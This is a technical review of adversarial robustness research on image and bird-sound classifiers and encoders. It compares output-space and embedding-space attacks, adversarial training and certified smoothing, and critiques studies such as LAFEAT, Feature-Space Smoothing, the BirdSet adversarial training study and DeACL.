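### Finding wrong predictions through internal features

If the trouble lies in the final scores or the loss, an attacker may get a better gradient from an earlier layer. Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, built an attack on this idea. They first train a small classifier on the output of each internal block, leaving the model itself unchanged. The attack then follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss on a mixture of final and internal scores:

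(1 − β) · (final scores / final margin) + β · (internal scores / internal margin)

The attacker tries several values of β. Dividing by the margins puts the two sets of scores on a similar scale and keeps the gradient from vanishing. Once the internal classifier misclassifies the input, the attack drops the internal term and targets only the final scores. The block just before the output was usually the most useful.

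LAFEAT is still an output-space attack, because it uses internal features only to guide its search for a wrong final label. The table covers six CIFAR-10 defences at a budget of about 8/255. It gives the accuracy their developers reported and the accuracy Yu and colleagues list for three attacks.

| Defence | Reported | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 56.4% | 55.5% | 53.1% | 52.9% |
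| Neural level sets | 79.7% | 79.8% | 40.2% | 39.8% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 69.0% | 36.6% | 35.9% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 73.1% | 36.5% | 35.1% |
| Stylized adversarial defence | 78.7% | 78.7% | 13.4% | 11.1% |
| Manifold regularization | 77.7% | 77.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% |

Some defences that looked far better than TRADES were much worse, and one had almost no robustness. Feature scattering is especially relevant because it trains on images altered to move the model's features, which makes it close to embedding-space adversarial training. Under PGD, this training seemed to protect the label for 69% of images, but the true figure is at most 35.9%. The training may still help, but only about half as much as the weaker attack suggested.

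Internal features account for only a small part of these corrections, because AutoAttack had already found most of the failures without them. Across 20 CIFAR-10 defences, LAFEAT lowered accuracy by 0.10 to 2.33 percentage points beyond AutoAttack's result, and by less than half a point for 15 of them. LAFEAT has a clearer advantage in speed. On four models, it needed between 4 and 160 steps to beat the result that AutoAttack's most effective component reached in 1,000.

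Yu and colleagues also trained two networks to compare defences. One received ordinary adversarial training, and the other also received adversarial training through small classifiers on its internal blocks. Under the full attack, accuracy was 41.05% for the first and 41.26% for the second. This 0.2-point difference, with only one network per defence, is too small to establish their conclusion that hardening internal features improves robustness. Clean accuracy differed more, at 79.56% for the first and 83.53% for the second.

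An attacker can also try to match another image's internal values, as Sabour and colleagues did. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) uses this approach against a CIFAR-10 classifier with a detector that checks for abnormal changes in the class scores when noise is added. The attack alters an image until its scores match those of an ordinary image from another category. It fooled the classifier every time, and the version of the detector that combined ten kinds of noise caught only 10% of the altered images. After a further adjustment to the attack, the detector caught none. Aiming only for a wrong label would not have required the rest of the scores to look normal.

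### Guarantees against every attack

Certification proves an upper limit on how far any attack can move an output. The usual method, randomized smoothing, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input and combines the model's outputs. A small deliberate change to the input then changes the distribution of noisy copies very little.

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) extends this from labels to any output with a distance measure, which can include an embedding. The method returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. To certify the result, it finds a larger ball around the same centre that will still contain more than half of the outputs after any permitted change to the input. If the maximum permitted change equals the noise's standard deviation, the larger ball must contain slightly more than 84% of the outputs before the change.

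After the attacker alters the input, the larger ball contains more than half of the new outputs, and the smallest ball around the new centre contains at least half, so the two balls share at least one output. The new ball's radius is at most R, so the two centres are at most 2R apart.

In practice, the method estimates the centre from a finite sample, so the limit becomes 3R and holds with 99% probability. For cosine distance, the limit rises to 10R because cosine distance satisfies only a weaker form of the triangle inequality. Since cosine distance never exceeds 2, the 10R limit is informative only when R is below 0.2.

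In one experiment, Kumar and Goldstein certified the boxes that a face detector draws. For changes to the image of Euclidean length up to 0.5, the new box was typically guaranteed to overlap the original by at least 80%. They tested fifty images, and each took one to three minutes. They did not test classifier embeddings.

Feature-Space Smoothing, the method of Xia and colleagues, certifies embeddings directly. It scales each embedding to length 1 and averages the embeddings of many noisy copies. Let c be the average cosine similarity between the noisy copies' embeddings and the original embedding, and let S = (1 + c)/2. If the attacker's change has Euclidean length at most ε and the noise has standard deviation σ, the similarity between the altered image's smoothed embedding and the original, unsmoothed embedding is at least

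2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

Here Φ(a) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The bound applies when Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than ε/σ. For example, if c is 0.9 and σ is 0.5, a change of length 0.25 leaves a similarity of at least 0.75, and a change of length 0.5 leaves at least 0.48. An encoder that is robust to random noise therefore gets a stronger guarantee.

Most encoders perform poorly on noisy images, so Xia and colleagues add one network that removes noise from the image and another that corrects the embedding, while keeping the encoder frozen. They tested three image encoders trained with text, using 2,500 photographs from 50 ImageNet categories. The table shows the share of photographs with a certified similarity above 0.5 at σ = 0.5. The last column gives the average length of change for which this guarantee holds.

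| Encoder | ε = 0.25, no added networks | ε = 0.25, with them | ε = 0.5, with them | Average certified length, with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2.6% | 94.3% | 37.2% | 0.455 |
| SigLIP 2 | 5.6% | 98.1% | 56.4% | 0.514 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.1% | 74.0% | 22.0% | 0.363 |

These lengths are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224-by-224 photograph by a single step of 1/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.52, so the guarantee does not cover every change allowed by even the smallest per-pixel budget. Xia and colleagues list other kinds of change, including per-pixel budgets, as future work. The bounds also have some sampling error, because Xia and colleagues estimate c from 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

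They also attacked the protected encoders, trying to reduce the cosine similarity. Against CLIP, with perturbations of length 0.5, neither PGD nor APGD, the improved version of PGD in AutoAttack, pushed any photograph's similarity down to 0.5. The share of photographs that would stay above 0.5 under any attack of that length is therefore between the certified 37.2% and 100%. At a length of 8, PGD left 79.8% above 0.5 and APGD left only 5.4%, so an evaluation that used only PGD would have greatly overstated the embedding's robustness.

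Xia and colleagues then certified labels, using a trained head that compares its output with one prototype per category. The results were close to those of ordinary randomized smoothing, which certifies only labels. With CLIP, the label was correct and certified for 72.6% of photographs at a length of 0.5, against 73.3% for ordinary smoothing.

At a length of 0.75, the head had certified correct labels for 63.6% of photographs, although only 0.8% had a certified embedding similarity above 0.5. Xia and colleagues explain this gap by noting that an embedding can move a long way without crossing a boundary, which is true in general but cannot account for most of the gap. Under their cosine formula, a label that is safe at a similarity of 0.5 or less needs more than 60 degrees of clear space around the embedding in every direction. At most two categories can have that much space without overlapping,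 and the test had 50. The trained head first converts the embedding into a new vector, which is probably much less sensitive to noise than the embedding.

The guarantees were far weaker for matching photographs to captions, which requires no trained head. With the same noise level, CLIP's best-matching caption was correct and certified for only 5.8% of photographs at a perturbation length of 0.125. At that length, 99.5% of the ImageNet photographs had a certified similarity above 0.5. The two tests used different photographs, but the main reason for the gap is that many captions have similar meanings, so the boundaries between them lie very close to the image's embedding.

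Smoothing also helped LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, against attacks far larger than any certificate covers. At a per-pixel budget of 16/255, an attack on the image encoder reduced the model's classification accuracy to 3.8%. With smoothing, which averaged only eight noisy copies per image, accuracy under the attack was 87.2%. This accuracy was measured rather than certified, so a better attack could lower it. The smoothed embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.600 to the originals. An adversarially trained encoder in the same test had a slightly higher similarity, 0.626, but the model classified only 29.0% of the images correctly with it.

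## Bird-sound classifiers trained and attacked both ways

The bounds above don't establish how much protection each kind of adversarial training gives in practice. Heinrich and colleagues tested this on bird-sound classifiers in a study first posted in July 2025 and since revised. They trained two models in three ways: with ordinary training, against output-space attacks, and against embedding-space attacks. They then tested every trained model against both kinds of attack. Output-space training usually protected best against both.

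The main aim was to make classifiers work better on unfamiliar recordings rather than to stop a real attacker. The attacks change the spectrogram, not the sound itself. Each column of the spectrogram summarises 2,048 audio samples, and neighbouring columns share seven-eighths of them, so some altered spectrograms may not correspond to any real sound. An attacker playing noise through a loudspeaker would have a harder task than the attacker in these tests.

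### Recordings and models

The recordings come from *BirdSet* (2024), a public collection with about 520,000 training recordings of nearly 10,000 species. For testing, it has more than 400 hours of field recordings in which people have marked 170,000 bird calls. The training recordings usually feature one bird, recorded clearly, whereas the test recordings come from stationary sensors that pick up background noise and several birds at once.

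Heinrich and colleagues used seven test sets from regions including the Amazon Basin and Hawaii. They trained a separate classifier for each, using only recordings of the species in that set. They used an eighth set, from the Powdermill Nature Reserve, to choose the perturbation budget for training.

The classifier receives five-second clips of sound. A clip may contain several species or none, so it gives each species its own score between 0 and 1, and the scores need not add up to 1.

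Both models use the same encoder design, a convolutional network called ConvNeXt-B. It turns a spectrogram into the 8-by-19 grid described earlier, with 1,024 numbers at each position. The first model, also called ConvNeXt, averages the grid and applies a linear head.

The second model, AudioProtoPNet, has a head designed to show which sounds led to a prediction. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2024), in *AudioProtoPNet*, introduced it. The head learns a set of prototypes for each species, 20 in the robustness study. A prototype p is a vector that represents one characteristic sound, such as a type of call. The head compares it with the embedding at every position in the grid and keeps the best match:

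s(p) = max over positions i of cos(z_i, p)

A species' score depends on a weighted sum of the matches to its own prototypes. The weights cannot be negative, so a better match can only raise the score. A user can see which part of the spectrogram matched which prototype.

The original AudioProtoPNet froze the encoder while training the head's prototypes. The robustness study trains the encoder and head together, so adversarial training can change both.

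### Two kinds of adversarial training with one loss

Even the ordinary training randomly alters the recordings in many ways, such as adding noise, shifting them in time and mixing several together. It also uses an asymmetric loss, which gives little weight to absent species that the model already scores low. Otherwise the many species missing from each clip would dominate training.

For adversarial training, Heinrich and colleagues adapted TRADES-AWP, which combines TRADES with changes to the model's own weights. Let p_θ(x) be the scores that a model with weights θ gives to spectrogram x. Training looks for

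min over θ of max over permitted v of the average of [ L(p_{θ+v}(x), y) + (1/λ) · L(p_{θ+v}(x + δ), p_{θ+v}(x)) ]

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is the TRADES penalty, applied here to the scores for the altered and unaltered spectrograms. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced TRADES, this term pushes the decision boundary away from the data. Heinrich and colleagues weight the two terms equally (λ = 1).

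The vector v is a harmful change to the weights, limited to 0.5% of the size of each layer's weights. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) proposed training against such changes because adversarially trained networks are often much more robust on their training examples than on new ones. For one CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 84% on the training images and 43% on the test images. The proposed training narrows this gap.

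The two adversarial methods differ only in how they choose δ. Output-space training looks for the change that most increases the classification loss, while embedding-space training looks for the one that most increases the average cosine distance between the original and altered grids. Both methods then use the formula above to adjust the model so that its scores match, and neither directly penalises movement of the embedding.

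Each attack during training uses a single FGSM step to save computation, whereas the version of TRADES-AWP in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) uses ten steps.

Embedding-space training also has to avoid the zero gradient at the unaltered input. Heinrich and colleagues slightly randomise the model's weights when computing each training attack, but take the reference embedding from the unrandomised model. The distance between the embeddings therefore starts above zero, and a single step can increase it.

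Both methods use a training budget of 0.1. The spectrogram values are standardised to a standard deviation of 1, so the attacker can change each value by up to a tenth of a standard deviation. Heinrich and colleagues chose this budget because it gave good results on unaltered Powdermill recordings, rather than to maximise robustness.

### Measuring the damage

The test attacks are stronger than the training attacks. They use ten steps of PGD from one random start, with a step size of one-fifth of the budget and budgets from 0.001 to 0.2.

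Heinrich and colleagues measure performance with class mean average precision (cmAP). For each species, they rank all clips from highest to lowest by the model's score for that species. For each clip that contains the species, they calculate the share of clips ranked at or above it that contain the species, then average these shares. If a species occurs in two clips, ranked first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. The cmAP is the mean of the average precisions for all species, so a rare bird counts as much as a common one.

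The Performance Robustness Score (PRS) compares cmAP before and after an attack:

PRS = min(1, exp(1 − cmAP before / cmAP after))

A tiny constant, omitted here, prevents division by zero. PRS is 1 if the attack does no damage and falls quickly as cmAP drops. A model that loses a tenth of its cmAP scores 0.89, and one that loses half scores 0.37. A model that scores 0.01 still keeps about 18% of its original cmAP.

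The score comes from *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues, 2023), which used forecast errors in place of cmAP. In the bird study, PRS measures how well the model still identifies birds, even when the attack aims only to move the embedding. Heinrich and colleagues do not report how far the untargeted attacks in that study moved the embedding. A high PRS under an embedding-space attack therefore means that the attack did little harm to the predictions, but the embedding may still have changed a lot.

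### Results of the untargeted attacks

The table gives the average PRS over the seven test sets.

| Model | Training | Embedding attack, 0.01 | Embedding attack, 0.05 | Embedding attack, 0.1 | Output attack, 0.001 | Output attack, 0.01 | Output attack, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.02 | <0.01 |
| ConvNeXt | Embedding-space | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.04 | <0.01 |
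| ConvNeXt | Output-space | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.10 | <0.01 |
| AudioProtoPNet | Ordinary | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.03 | <0.01 |
| AudioProtoPNet | Embedding-space | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.09 | <0.01 |
| AudioProtoPNet | Output-space | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.15 | <0.01 |

Under an embedding-space attack with a budget of 0.05, AudioProtoPNet scores 0.02 after ordinary training, 0.09 after embedding-space training and 0.56 after output-space training. These scores correspond to keeping roughly 20%, 29% and 63% of the original cmAP. Embedding-space training gave some protection against embedding-space attacks at this budget, but none at 0.01, where ConvNeXt did slightly worse than after ordinary training.

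Heinrich and colleagues trained every model five times but tested only the run with the lowest validation loss, so they give no measure of how much the results vary between runs. They did train separate models for each of the seven test sets, and for AudioProtoPNet, output-space training beat embedding-space training on all seven, under both the embedding attack at 0.05 and the output attack at 0.01. ConvNeXt had an exception on the Amazon Basin test set, where embedding-space training did better under the embedding attack at 0.05, with a PRS of 0.27 against 0.22.

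Output-space training raised PRS more under embedding-space attacks than under output-space attacks. At a budget of 0.05, it raised AudioProtoPNet's PRS by 0.54 under the embedding-space attack and by almost nothing under the output-space attack. At 0.01, the gains were similar, at 0.15 and 0.12 respectively, or about 12 or 13 percentage points of the original cmAP in each case. The large difference therefore appears only at budgets where the output-space attack ruins every model's performance.

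As expected, the output attack does more damage, because it raises the classification loss, which is closely related to the performance that PRS measures. The embedding attacker may use much of its budget to move the embedding in ways that don't affect the head's output. The PRS of 0.56 under the embedding attack is far from the worst case. Both attackers choose from the same set of altered spectrograms, and the output attacker finds some that reduce the same model's PRS to less than 0.01.

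Protection against output attacks is also weak for a model trained at a budget of 0.1. An attack at half that budget brings PRS below 0.01, whereas the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy at its full training budget. The data and tasks are very different, but the single-step attacks used in training are a likely cause of the weak protection, since training against FGSM can fail to protect against PGD.

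AudioProtoPNet gained much more from output-space training than ConvNeXt did. Its prototype head alone does not explain the difference, since the two models were almost equally vulnerable to attack after ordinary training. Heinrich and colleagues leave finding the cause to future work.

### What the attacks do to the embeddings

Heinrich and colleagues also plotted the embeddings of the ordinarily trained models using UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. They attacked clips of the five most common species in the Amazon Basin set with a budget of 0.05. Embedding-space attacks destroyed the clusters that clips of the same species had formed. Output-space attacks preserved some of the clusters' structure, although they damaged the predictions at least as much.

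They conclude that output-space attacks disrupt the embedding space "more structurally", but the plots support the view that embedding-space attacks disrupt its structure more. Output-space attacks can change predictions with less disruption because a small movement towards a decision boundary can be enough. UMAP does not preserve distances reliably, so the plots are only rough evidence of how far the embeddings moved.

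### Better results on unaltered recordings

Adversarial training raised average performance on unaltered inputs here, although it usually lowers accuracy on them. The table shows cmAP without an attack, averaged over all seven test sets and separately for three of them.

| Model | Training | Average | Amazon Basin | High Sierra Nevada | Hawaii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Ordinary | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
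| ConvNeXt | Embedding-space | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| ConvNeXt | Output-space | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| AudioProtoPNet | Ordinary | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| AudioProtoPNet | Embedding-space | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| AudioProtoPNet | Output-space | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The improvement depends partly on the measure. Top-1 accuracy is the share of clips in which the model's highest-scoring species is present. Output-space training raised ConvNeXt's average top-1 accuracy only from 0.56 to 0.57. It lowered top-1 accuracy from 0.61 to 0.53 in the High Sierra Nevada and from 0.38 to 0.33 in Hawaii.

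Heinrich and colleagues suggest that adversarial training helps most when the test recordings differ greatly from the training recordings. To estimate that difference, they passed both kinds of recording through Perch v2, another bird-sound model, and compared the distributions of its embeddings. Larger differences tended to go with larger gains in cmAP, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for embedding-space training and 0.43 for output-space training. With seven test sets, even the 0.75 correlation falls just short of statistical significance at the 5% level.

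Most of the gain may not come from the adversarial inputs. On the Powdermill recordings, embedding-space training with a budget of only 0.001 raised ConvNeXt's cmAP from 0.47 to 0.54, as much as training with a budget of 0.1. An embedding attack that small barely harms even an ordinarily trained model, so learning to resist it should make little difference.

A likelier source is something the adversarial methods share and ordinary training lacks, such as the changes to the weights or the extra loss term. Testing this would require a model trained with these parts but without adversarial inputs, which the study does not include. Without such a model, it is also hard to say how much of the robustness gained over ordinary training comes from the attacks. The comparison between output-space and embedding-space training is cleaner because only the choice of δ differs.

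### Attacking the prototypes

AudioProtoPNet's explanations are useful only if a small change to a recording cannot make it match the wrong prototypes. Heinrich and colleagues tested this with a targeted embedding-space attack. They picked one of the model's prototypes at random as the target z* and minimised

D_min(f(x′), z*) = min over positions i of [ 1 − max(0, cos(z′_i, z*)) ]

where z′_i is the altered embedding at position i. The distance is small if any one position in the grid closely resembles the prototype.

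This objective suits the head, which also keeps only the best match. Suppose the cosine similarities to the target at a grid's three positions are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, so the distance is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the attacker raises the last similarity to 0.8, the distance falls to 0.2 and the head registers a match of 0.8, whatever happens at the other positions. If the objective averaged over positions, the attacker would instead gain by making the whole recording resemble one call.

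The attacker needs the prototype, which is part of the head, as well as access to the encoder. A stronger match to the prototype raises its species' score or leaves it unchanged. The attack is therefore close to a targeted output-space attack, although it targets only one of the species' 20 prototypes and ignores the labels.

The Deformation Robustness Score (DRS) measures how much closer the embedding came to the target:

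DRS = min(1, exp(1 − D_min before / D_min after))

In the example, the distance halves and DRS is 0.37. A score of 1 means that the embedding came no closer. The Total Adversarial Robustness Score (TARS) combines this with the effect on performance:

TARS = 2 · PRS · DRS / (PRS + DRS)

The combined score is the harmonic mean of PRS and DRS, so it is high only if both are high. The wind-power study introduced it because an attack can miss its target and still ruin a forecast. PRS measures only the damage to the forecast, while DRS measures only progress towards the target.

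The table gives the results for AudioProtoPNet at a budget of 0.1. The last column converts DRS into the approximate share of the original distance that remained after the attack.

| Training | PRS | DRS | TARS | Distance remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 77% |
| Embedding-space | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 83% |
| Output-space | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 94% |

The scores are averages over the test sets, so TARS differs slightly from the harmonic mean of the PRS and DRS in the same row. At a budget of 0.01, TARS was 0.90 or 0.91 after each of the three kinds of training. At 0.2, it was 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.27 after embedding-space training and 0.57 after output-space training.

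DRS, the study's only direct measurement of the embedding under attack, is also higher with output-space training. But most of the increase in TARS from 0.27 to 0.65 comes from better classification. TARS would have been about 0.30 if output-space training had raised only DRS, and about 0.61 if it had raised only PRS.

Even against an ordinarily trained model and with a budget of 0.2, the attack left about three-quarters of the original distance to the target prototype. On photographs, Sabour and colleagues had cut the distance to 12% of the original at a late layer. Heinrich and colleagues take their own result as a sign that the embeddings do not easily align with an arbitrary prototype.

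A weak search could also explain part of it. At each step, the gradient comes only from the position that best matches the prototype. If no position has a positive similarity to the prototype, the distance is exactly 1 and the gradient is zero, so the attack cannot make progress.

On two test sets, the output-trained model's DRS rose from 0.95 to 0.96 when the attack budget doubled from 0.05 to 0.1. A perfect search for the same targets could not do worse with the larger budget, because every change allowed at 0.05 is also allowed at 0.1. The difference is tiny and may come from the random choice of prototypes, but it justifies repeating the test with more steps and several starting points.

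Heinrich and colleagues treat a high TARS as evidence of stable explanations, which goes somewhat beyond what they measured. An attack could leave the distance to one random prototype unchanged and still change which of the other prototypes match, or where in the recording they match. They propose further tests of the explanations, including user studies.

### Why embedding-space training did worse

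The shared loss may explain why embedding-space training gave weak results. When an attack moves the embedding only in directions that don't affect the head's output, the scores already match and the model has nothing to correct. Output-space attacks are built to change the scores, so the model has more to correct. This may also make the embedding more stable in the directions that affect the head's output.

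The results are therefore evidence against using embedding-space attacks to choose training inputs for this particular loss, but not against training that pulls the two embeddings together, as many self-supervised methods do. A fairer test of embedding-space training would replace the second term of the loss with the distance between the embeddings and keep everything else the same.

The size of the gains is also somewhat uncertain because the test attack was modest. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found that TRADES training can mask a network's gradients, making it look more robust under ten-step PGD than it is. One CIFAR-100 network had 28.7% accuracy under that attack and 10.4% under AutoAttack.

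The problem was worst when the two terms of the loss had equal weight, as they do in the bird study. With that weighting, Li and colleagues trained ten networks at each of several batch sizes and learning rates. Every network was at least eight percentage points more accurate under ten-step PGD than under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. At other weightings, smaller batches made the problem more likely, and the bird study's batches of 64 were smaller than any in those tests.

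Gradient masking cannot be inflating scores under output attacks by much at a budget of 0.05, because PGD already brings every model close to zero. It could still inflate the output-trained models' scores under embedding attacks, including AudioProtoPNet's 0.56. In their wind-power study, Heinrich and colleagues used 100 attack steps after checking that 200 did no more damage. Repeating that check here and adding a gradient-free attack would help show how much of the 0.56 reflects actual robustness.

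Both bird-sound models also use the same encoder design, so the study cannot show whether output-space training would have the same advantage with a different one, such as a transformer.

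## Self-supervised image encoders hardened at the embedding and attacked at the task

DeACL is a training method that penalises movement of the embedding itself, which the embedding-space training in the bird-sound study did not do. It needs no labels, so the developer of a public encoder can use it before anyone has built a head. In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) applied DeACL to an image encoder. The encoder then resisted most embedding-space attacks but almost no output-space attacks.

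### Hardening an encoder without labels

DeACL grew out of contrastive learning, which trains an encoder on unlabelled photographs. The developer makes two altered views of each photograph, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and trains the encoder to give them similar embeddings. An encoder could satisfy that by giving every image the same embedding, so the loss also pushes apart views of different photographs:

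−log [ e^(cos(z_a, z_b)/τ) / ( e^(cos(z_a, z_b)/τ) + Σ_i e^(cos(z_a, z_i)/τ) ) ]

Here z_a and z_b are the embeddings of two views of one photograph, the z_i come from other photographs, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity.

Adversarial contrastive learning adds attacked views. RoCL alters one view so that its embedding moves away from its partner's, then trains the encoder to bring them back together. ACL attacks both views, and AdvCL adds a view that keeps only fine detail, along with guidance from an encoder trained on ImageNet. All three train the encoder from scratch, which is slow. Contrastive learning may need ten times as many passes through the data as supervised training, and adversarial training may make each pass take seven times as long, so combining them would take about 70 times as long.

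Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*, separated the two jobs, which brings the cost in this example down to about 17 times. DeACL starts with an ordinary self-supervised encoder f, freezes it, and trains a second encoder g to minimise

[1 − cos(g(x), f(x))] + λ · [1 − cos(g(x′), g(x))]

The first term keeps g close to the original encoder f on unaltered images, which preserves what f has learned. The second keeps the embeddings of an image and its attacked copy x′ close together, and λ = 2 gives it twice the weight of the first. Without the first term, g could again give every image the same embedding. The attack uses five steps of PGD on g to move g(x′) away from f(x). The loss has the same structure as TRADES, with embeddings in place of predicted probabilities. Pulling g(x′) directly towards f(x)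 worked less well.

Zhang and colleagues tested the encoders by freezing them and training linear heads on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. They then attacked the whole classifier through its output. The attack budget was 8/255 in both training and testing.

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | Training time (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 79.90% | 39.54% | 23.38% | 3.18 |
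| ACL | 77.88% | 42.87% | 39.13% | 2.65 |
| AdvCL | 80.85% | 50.45% | 42.57% | 12.60 |
| DeACL | 80.17% | 53.95% | 45.31% | 0.45 |

Embedding-space training can therefore give substantial protection against output-space attacks. With ordinary supervised adversarial training, the same network reached 46.19% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than a percentage point above DeACL, although DeACL trained the encoder without labels. *ProFeAT* (2024) treats DeACL as the best earlier method and proposes a successor.

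### One hardened encoder, three tasks

These results come from a small network, ResNet-18, on tiny photographs. To test whether the protection extends to encoders that serve many tasks, Kowalczuk and colleagues applied DeACL to DINO, the self-supervised vision transformer that preceded DINOv2, using ImageNet photographs. They then trained linear heads for classification, segmentation and depth estimation. They also tested DINOv2 without hardening it.

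Every attack had a budget of 8/255 and took 20 steps of size 2/255 from a random start. The embedding-space attack maximised Euclidean distance. A vision transformer produces one embedding for each patch and one, the class token, for the whole image. The attack targeted the class token for classification and the patch embeddings for the other two tasks.

The output-space attack on the classifier was ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy loss. For segmentation, the attacker has to spoil a label at every pixel, and gains nothing by making a wrong pixel more wrong. SegPGD therefore divides the pixels at each step t into those the model still labels correctly and those it already gets wrong, and maximises

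[ (1 − λ_t) · (sum of losses on correct pixels) + λ_t · (sum of losses on wrong pixels) ] / (number of pixels)

The weight λ_t starts at zero, so the attack first concentrates on pixels that are still classified correctly. The weight then rises steadily until correctly and incorrectly classified pixels count about equally, which makes misclassified pixels less likely to return to their correct labels.

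The depth attack maximises the loss used to train the depth head, which has two terms. The first measures the error in the logarithm of each pixel's depth, with a discount for error shared across the whole image. The second measures how much the error changes between neighbouring pixels, at several scales. Distorting the shape of a room therefore raises the loss more than making everything look farther away by the same factor.

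The table compares the original and hardened DINO encoders. The score for CityScapes, a set of street scenes, is the overlap between predicted and correct regions. The score for depth is the typical error, so lower is better.

| Task | Encoder | No attack | Embedding-space attack | Output-space attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Original | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Hardened | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
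| STL-10 accuracy | Original | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| STL-10 accuracy | Hardened | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| CityScapes overlap | Original | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| CityScapes overlap | Hardened | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Indoor depth error | Original | 0.61 | 1.28 | 1.79 |
| Indoor depth error | Hardened | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.71 |

On CIFAR-10, hardening raised accuracy by 72 points under the embedding-space attack but by only two under the output-space attack, where accuracy stayed well below the 10% expected from guessing. In depth estimation, it cut the extra error caused by the embedding-space attack from 0.67 to 0.24, but that caused by the output-space attack only from 1.18 to 1.03. Hardening also reduced performance somewhat on unaltered images in every task, most of all in segmentation.

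Most of the gain in robustness to embedding-space attacks came in about the first ten of 100 passes through the data. Robustness to output-space attacks hardly changed during training, except on STL-10, where it rose over the first 20 passes.

### Why the output-space attack still succeeds

Both attackers choose from the same permitted images, so the embedding-space attacker could also have found the ones that fooled the classifier. We still have to explain why training left so many of these images and why the embedding-space attack did not find them.

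Kowalczuk and colleagues attribute the training's failure to a mismatch between training and test data. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested on CIFAR-10, whereas this encoder was trained on ImageNet and tested on other datasets. The results on STL-10 support this explanation. Its photographs come from ImageNet, and it is the only classification dataset on which hardening raised accuracy under the output-space attack by more than three points. Nern and colleagues saw a similar pattern in an encoder that was hardened on ImageNet with output-space attacks and kept 85% accuracy on scenes but 16% on CIFAR-10. Even on STL-10, though, accuracy was 60 points lower under the output-space attack than under the embedding-space attack. A test on ImageNet itself would show how much of the weakness remains when the data match, but the benchmark does not include one.

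The hardening used a budget of 4/255, half the 8/255 used in the tests. That could easily leave harmful images between 4/255 and 8/255, which training didn't cover. Testing the same encoder at 4/255 would show whether the protection holds within the range it trained on, but Kowalczuk and colleagues don't report that either.

Two further differences from the original recipe may matter. Kowalczuk and colleagues used no weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the weights slightly at each update. When Zhang and colleagues cut weight decay almost to zero, DeACL's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 45.31% to 34.77%, a drop far too small to explain 2% accuracy by itself. Kowalczuk and colleagues also say they made the training attacks on the original encoder, while Zhang and colleagues made them on the encoder being trained. If that description is accurate, the hardened encoder was never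 trained against attacks on its current weights.

The embedding-space attack left 73% of the CIFAR-10 labels intact against the same encoder with the same budget, which the points above don't explain. This is most likely because the direction in which an attack moves the embedding matters as well as the distance. DeACL reduces the movement overall, without information about which directions a future head will use. The output-space attack has that information and can use its whole budget to move the embedding in those directions.

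The mismatch between distance measures may add to the problem. DeACL penalises changes in the embedding's direction but not its length, while the test attack maximises Euclidean distance. After hardening, the attack may most easily increase that distance by lengthening the embedding, which often leaves a linear head's label unchanged. Running the embedding-space attack with cosine distance would test this.

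*Backbone is All You Need* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the head's directions matter. It examines detectors of AI-generated images built on frozen public encoders, where the attacker has the encoder but not the detector. The detectors substantially resisted PGD on the encoder's output, but resisted much less when the attacker trained a linear layer on top of the encoder and attacked that layer's output. Even this substitute for the real head gave the search a more useful direction. These encoders had no adversarial training, so the result supports the explanation but doesn't test it on DeACL.

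In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested DINOv2 and CLIP on images altered by ordinary edits such as JPEG compression and blurring. They found that average classification accuracy was roughly a linear function of how much the embeddings changed. The size of the change is a reasonable guide to the loss of accuracy from such edits because nobody chooses its direction, but it can be a poor guide when an attacker does.

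### Newer encoders

The benchmark comes from a workshop paper, and its only hardened encoder is the original DINO. Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment, with hardening and both kinds of attack, on DINOv2 or DINOv3, though later work covers parts of it.

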